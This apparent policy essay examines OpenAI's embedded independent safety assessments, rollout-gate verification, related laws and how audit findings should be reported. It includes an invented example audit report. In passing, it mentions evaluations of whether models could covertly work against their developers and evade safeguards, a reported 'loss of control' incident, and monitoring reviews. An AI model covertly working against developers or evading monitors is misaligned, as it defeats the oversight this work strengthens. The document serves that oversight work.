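In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

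None of these first assessments covers a rollout gate. OpenAI says they focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). There, thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The closest thing to a gate test is a second Transluce assessment planned for early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions, but the two sides haven't finalised the details.

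The agreements still matter for gates, because a gate depends on evaluations and monitoring. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's evaluations miss deception, a pass based on those evaluations is less reliable. A favourable finding would give more reason to trust the results, but it wouldn't show that an approver used them.

In duration and access, the pilots fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, which is long enough for AAL-2. But an AAL-2 audit would also cover governance records and company practices more broadly. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and the nonprofit says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

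Some of the terms would seriously hinder anyone verifying a gate. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when OpenAI staff who aren't on a pre-approved list contact Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An engineer who has seen access widened before approval may not want to mention it if the company will know about the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. A rollout verifier would want those messages to check whether an approver really asked an engineer about an anomaly.

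OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and OpenAI has a process for giving formal statements about what assessors learn informally. Apollo needs such a statement to publish anything it learned from staff, unless it can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is better than the arrangement in the summer pilot, because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

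Transluce has a similar right to report which of its access requests OpenAI declined, but it can't publish results about models used only internally. If the same term applied to a gate test, the best evidence for the fourth claim could go unpublished. A model that fails its first gate stays internal, so the verifier could publish findings about releases that went ahead but not about one the gate stopped. Transluce's full findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which could act on them, but outsiders would still have to rely on the company's account.

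Independence also differs among the four. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, and thezvi compares it to contract work for the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for approving assessors' team members in many cases and for setting different terms for each organisation. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to check the article against the assessors' own accounts. Transluce confirms that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce embeds there, but describes the purpose as screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, and a verifier can make it harder to abuse by reporting how many people the developer rejected and the reasons it gave.

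### What laws and commitments ask for

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, takes a "trust but verify" approach. Frontier AI companies are trusted to design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

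California has not yet settled how detailed a developer's framework should be, and the answer will decide how much a rollout verifier can check. If a framework names the stages, the criteria and the person who decides, the verifier can compare each of these with the records, but almost any rollout would comply with a promise to "expand access gradually as confidence grows". Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, which matters here because a power to verify is of limited use without people who can do the work.

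The EU's Code of Practice goes further on the decision itself by requiring signatories to justify it. But staged access is only one of the code's examples of safety measures, so a signatory could release a model to everyone at once and still comply.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and five other technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for the accord's commitment to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A release gate is a safety control, so an external auditor under the accord could reasonably ask to test one, but would have no legal means to insist if OpenAI refused.

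A court can order a company to produce documents and its staff to testify, as the Safety and Security Committee's chair did in Musk's lawsuit. ITPro reports that California has also sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Courts usually order such evidence long after the release, however, and only for matters relevant to the case.

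### Compliance and adequacy

In the invented rollout, a compliance review would recalculate the failure rate and trace the decision, while an adequacy review would assess whether the limit of 1 in 10,000 sessions is low enough. If the full release produces 10 million sessions, that rate would mean about 1,000 serious failures. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model helps people do in those sessions, and a verifier can't determine that by sampling approvals.

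A developer that promises less is also easier to find compliant. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 clean sessions would be enough, instead of nearly 30,000, and the rollout could pass its second gate much sooner. If customers see only the word "compliant", they may prefer this developer to one that set a strict limit and narrowly missed it. A compliance report should therefore state the criterion in full, even if the verifier expresses no opinion on it.

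Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both kinds of review, comparing a company's practices with its own policies, with regulations and with industry best practice. Adequacy is harder to judge for rollout gates because no accepted standard specifies a tolerable failure rate. A verifier can still find a gate inadequate if the stage is too small to meet its own criterion or the approver has no power to delay the launch.

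METR (2025) carried out a narrow review of this second kind before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had tested whether a malicious actor could retrain the model to exceed the danger thresholds in its risk framework. The answer was especially important because anyone can download the model's weights, so OpenAI could not withdraw it after release. METR reviewed the method and results and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope. The review could improve the evidence for the release decision, but METR did not set out to test whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

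### A weak finding and a strong one

Suppose that a verifier has finished examining the second gate of the invented rollout. A weak report might read:

> The verifier reviewed the developer's staged rollout controls and found them effective. The safeguard failure rate was within the developer's limit, and the responsible manager approved the expansion.

A verifier could accurately report that a developer's rollout controls were "effective" and still leave readers unable to tell which version of the model the finding covers, whether the verifier recalculated the failure rate or copied it from the dashboard, or whether anyone tested the API. "Effective" could mean that the developer followed its procedure, that the procedure was good, or both. If the finding has no date, the developer could go on quoting it for years.

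A stronger report on the same gate might read:

> The verifier examined the developer's decision on 30 March to widen access from 10,000 accounts to 200,000, covering use of the model through the chat application and the API from 2 to 29 March. The developer declined to provide its contractors' logs, so the verifier has no conclusion about access through contractors. The annex gives the hashes of the model, system prompt and filter settings, and the serving logs record this configuration for all 30,000 sessions by admitted users. On 20 February, the developer set a criterion of 95% confidence that serious safeguard failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. Its procedure counts only the failures that reviewers find. They read all 30,000 sessions and found none, and the verifier recalculated the result and agrees that it passes under this procedure. However, when the verifier planted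 100 known failures in the review queue, reviewers caught 80. At that catch rate, the data support a limit of only about 1 in 8,000, which does not meet the criterion. No severe incident was open, and the designated approver signed after the final results arrived and before access widened. In a separate test with dummy accounts, the approver held an expansion after receiving a seeded bad result. Seven accounts without permission produced 200 further sessions. The developer had withdrawn access from four of them and could not explain the other three. The verifier concludes that the developer followed its gate procedure, but that the procedure does not support the developer's stated failure rate. This finding does not cover the other two gates, and it expires on 30 September, or earlier if the developer changes the model, the safeguards, the criterion or the approver.

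The strong version of the conclusion is mixed, and a developer would probably prefer the weak version for marketing. The strong version is more useful to a customer because it identifies a problem that the developer could fix before the third gate, by improving its review or extending the stage. The problem doesn't depend on the exact catch rate. Even at 87%, the top of the 95% interval, the data would support a limit of only about 1 in 8,700.

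The report deals with refused access by leaving contractors out of its conclusion. When a company refuses without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors go further and draw an adverse inference, as established audit standards allow, with a fair process for settling disagreements. In this case, the verifier might conclude that the developer has not shown that it controls access through contractors. Without such an inference, a developer could keep a bad result out of a report by withholding the records that would reveal it.

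A finding needs more than an expiry date, because a change to a filter can make it obsolete the next day. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift and want findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them stop holding. For example, METR and Redwood's summer review of OpenAI's monitoring assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system during the review. The findings remain useful evidence about the July system, but a reader in November would need to know what had changed.

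The developer should see a draft so it can correct factual errors and ask for secrets to be removed. The verifier can limit the developer's influence on the report by listing each substantive correction and marking each redaction, with a sentence on whether it affects the conclusion. The developer's board and, where appropriate, a regulator should get the full text.

### Delay, box-ticking and false reassurance

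An AAL-2 audit takes months, while major model releases come roughly 110 days apart. If every gate required a full audit, the developer might still be waiting to widen access to one model when the next was ready. A delay can also reduce safety, for example by keeping a security model from people who would use it to fix vulnerabilities.

Much of the work doesn't need to delay a release, however. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining release gates in depth once or twice a year, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring in between. Before stage two of the invented rollout began, a verifier could check in an afternoon that the criterion had a date and that the stage was large enough to meet it. Software could match exposure changes with approvals while the stage ran, and interviews and sampling could follow. Findings that arrive after an expansion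 can't protect the people already exposed to a bad release, so it may still be worth waiting for an independent recalculation at the last gate or when a model has unusually dangerous capabilities.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A developer that knows the verifier's checklist can produce whatever is on it, such as a signature. Financial auditing still has this problem after decades of practice, as the PCAOB's criticism of how auditors tested management reviews shows. But the PCAOB found those weak audits because it inspects the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only validating the developer's. Both proposals would help, though a new inspectorate would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and the developers.

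False reassurance is the most serious of the three objections, because a misleading report can leave people worse off than no report. A customer who would have tested a model carefully may skip the tests after reading that independent experts examined it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be accurate about one system and still mislead people about the company. One version of this, which they call portfolio blindness, occurs when auditors examine a well-controlled flagship product and miss a riskier model elsewhere. The statement "Independent assessors work inside OpenAI" could mislead customers in the same way if they assume that the assessors are checking release decisions.

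A clear scope and an expiry date reduce the danger for people who read the report, but do little for people who see only a headline or a badge on a website. A verifier can therefore require a contract that bars the developer from quoting the conclusion without the scope and exceptions, and allows the verifier to publicly correct a misleading summary.

Verifiers can also be overconfident in their own methods. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A rollout verifier with 600,000 sessions to review from stage three would probably need AI agents too. It should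 plant known failures in the material its agents read, and publish the share they catch alongside the share the developer's reviewers catch.
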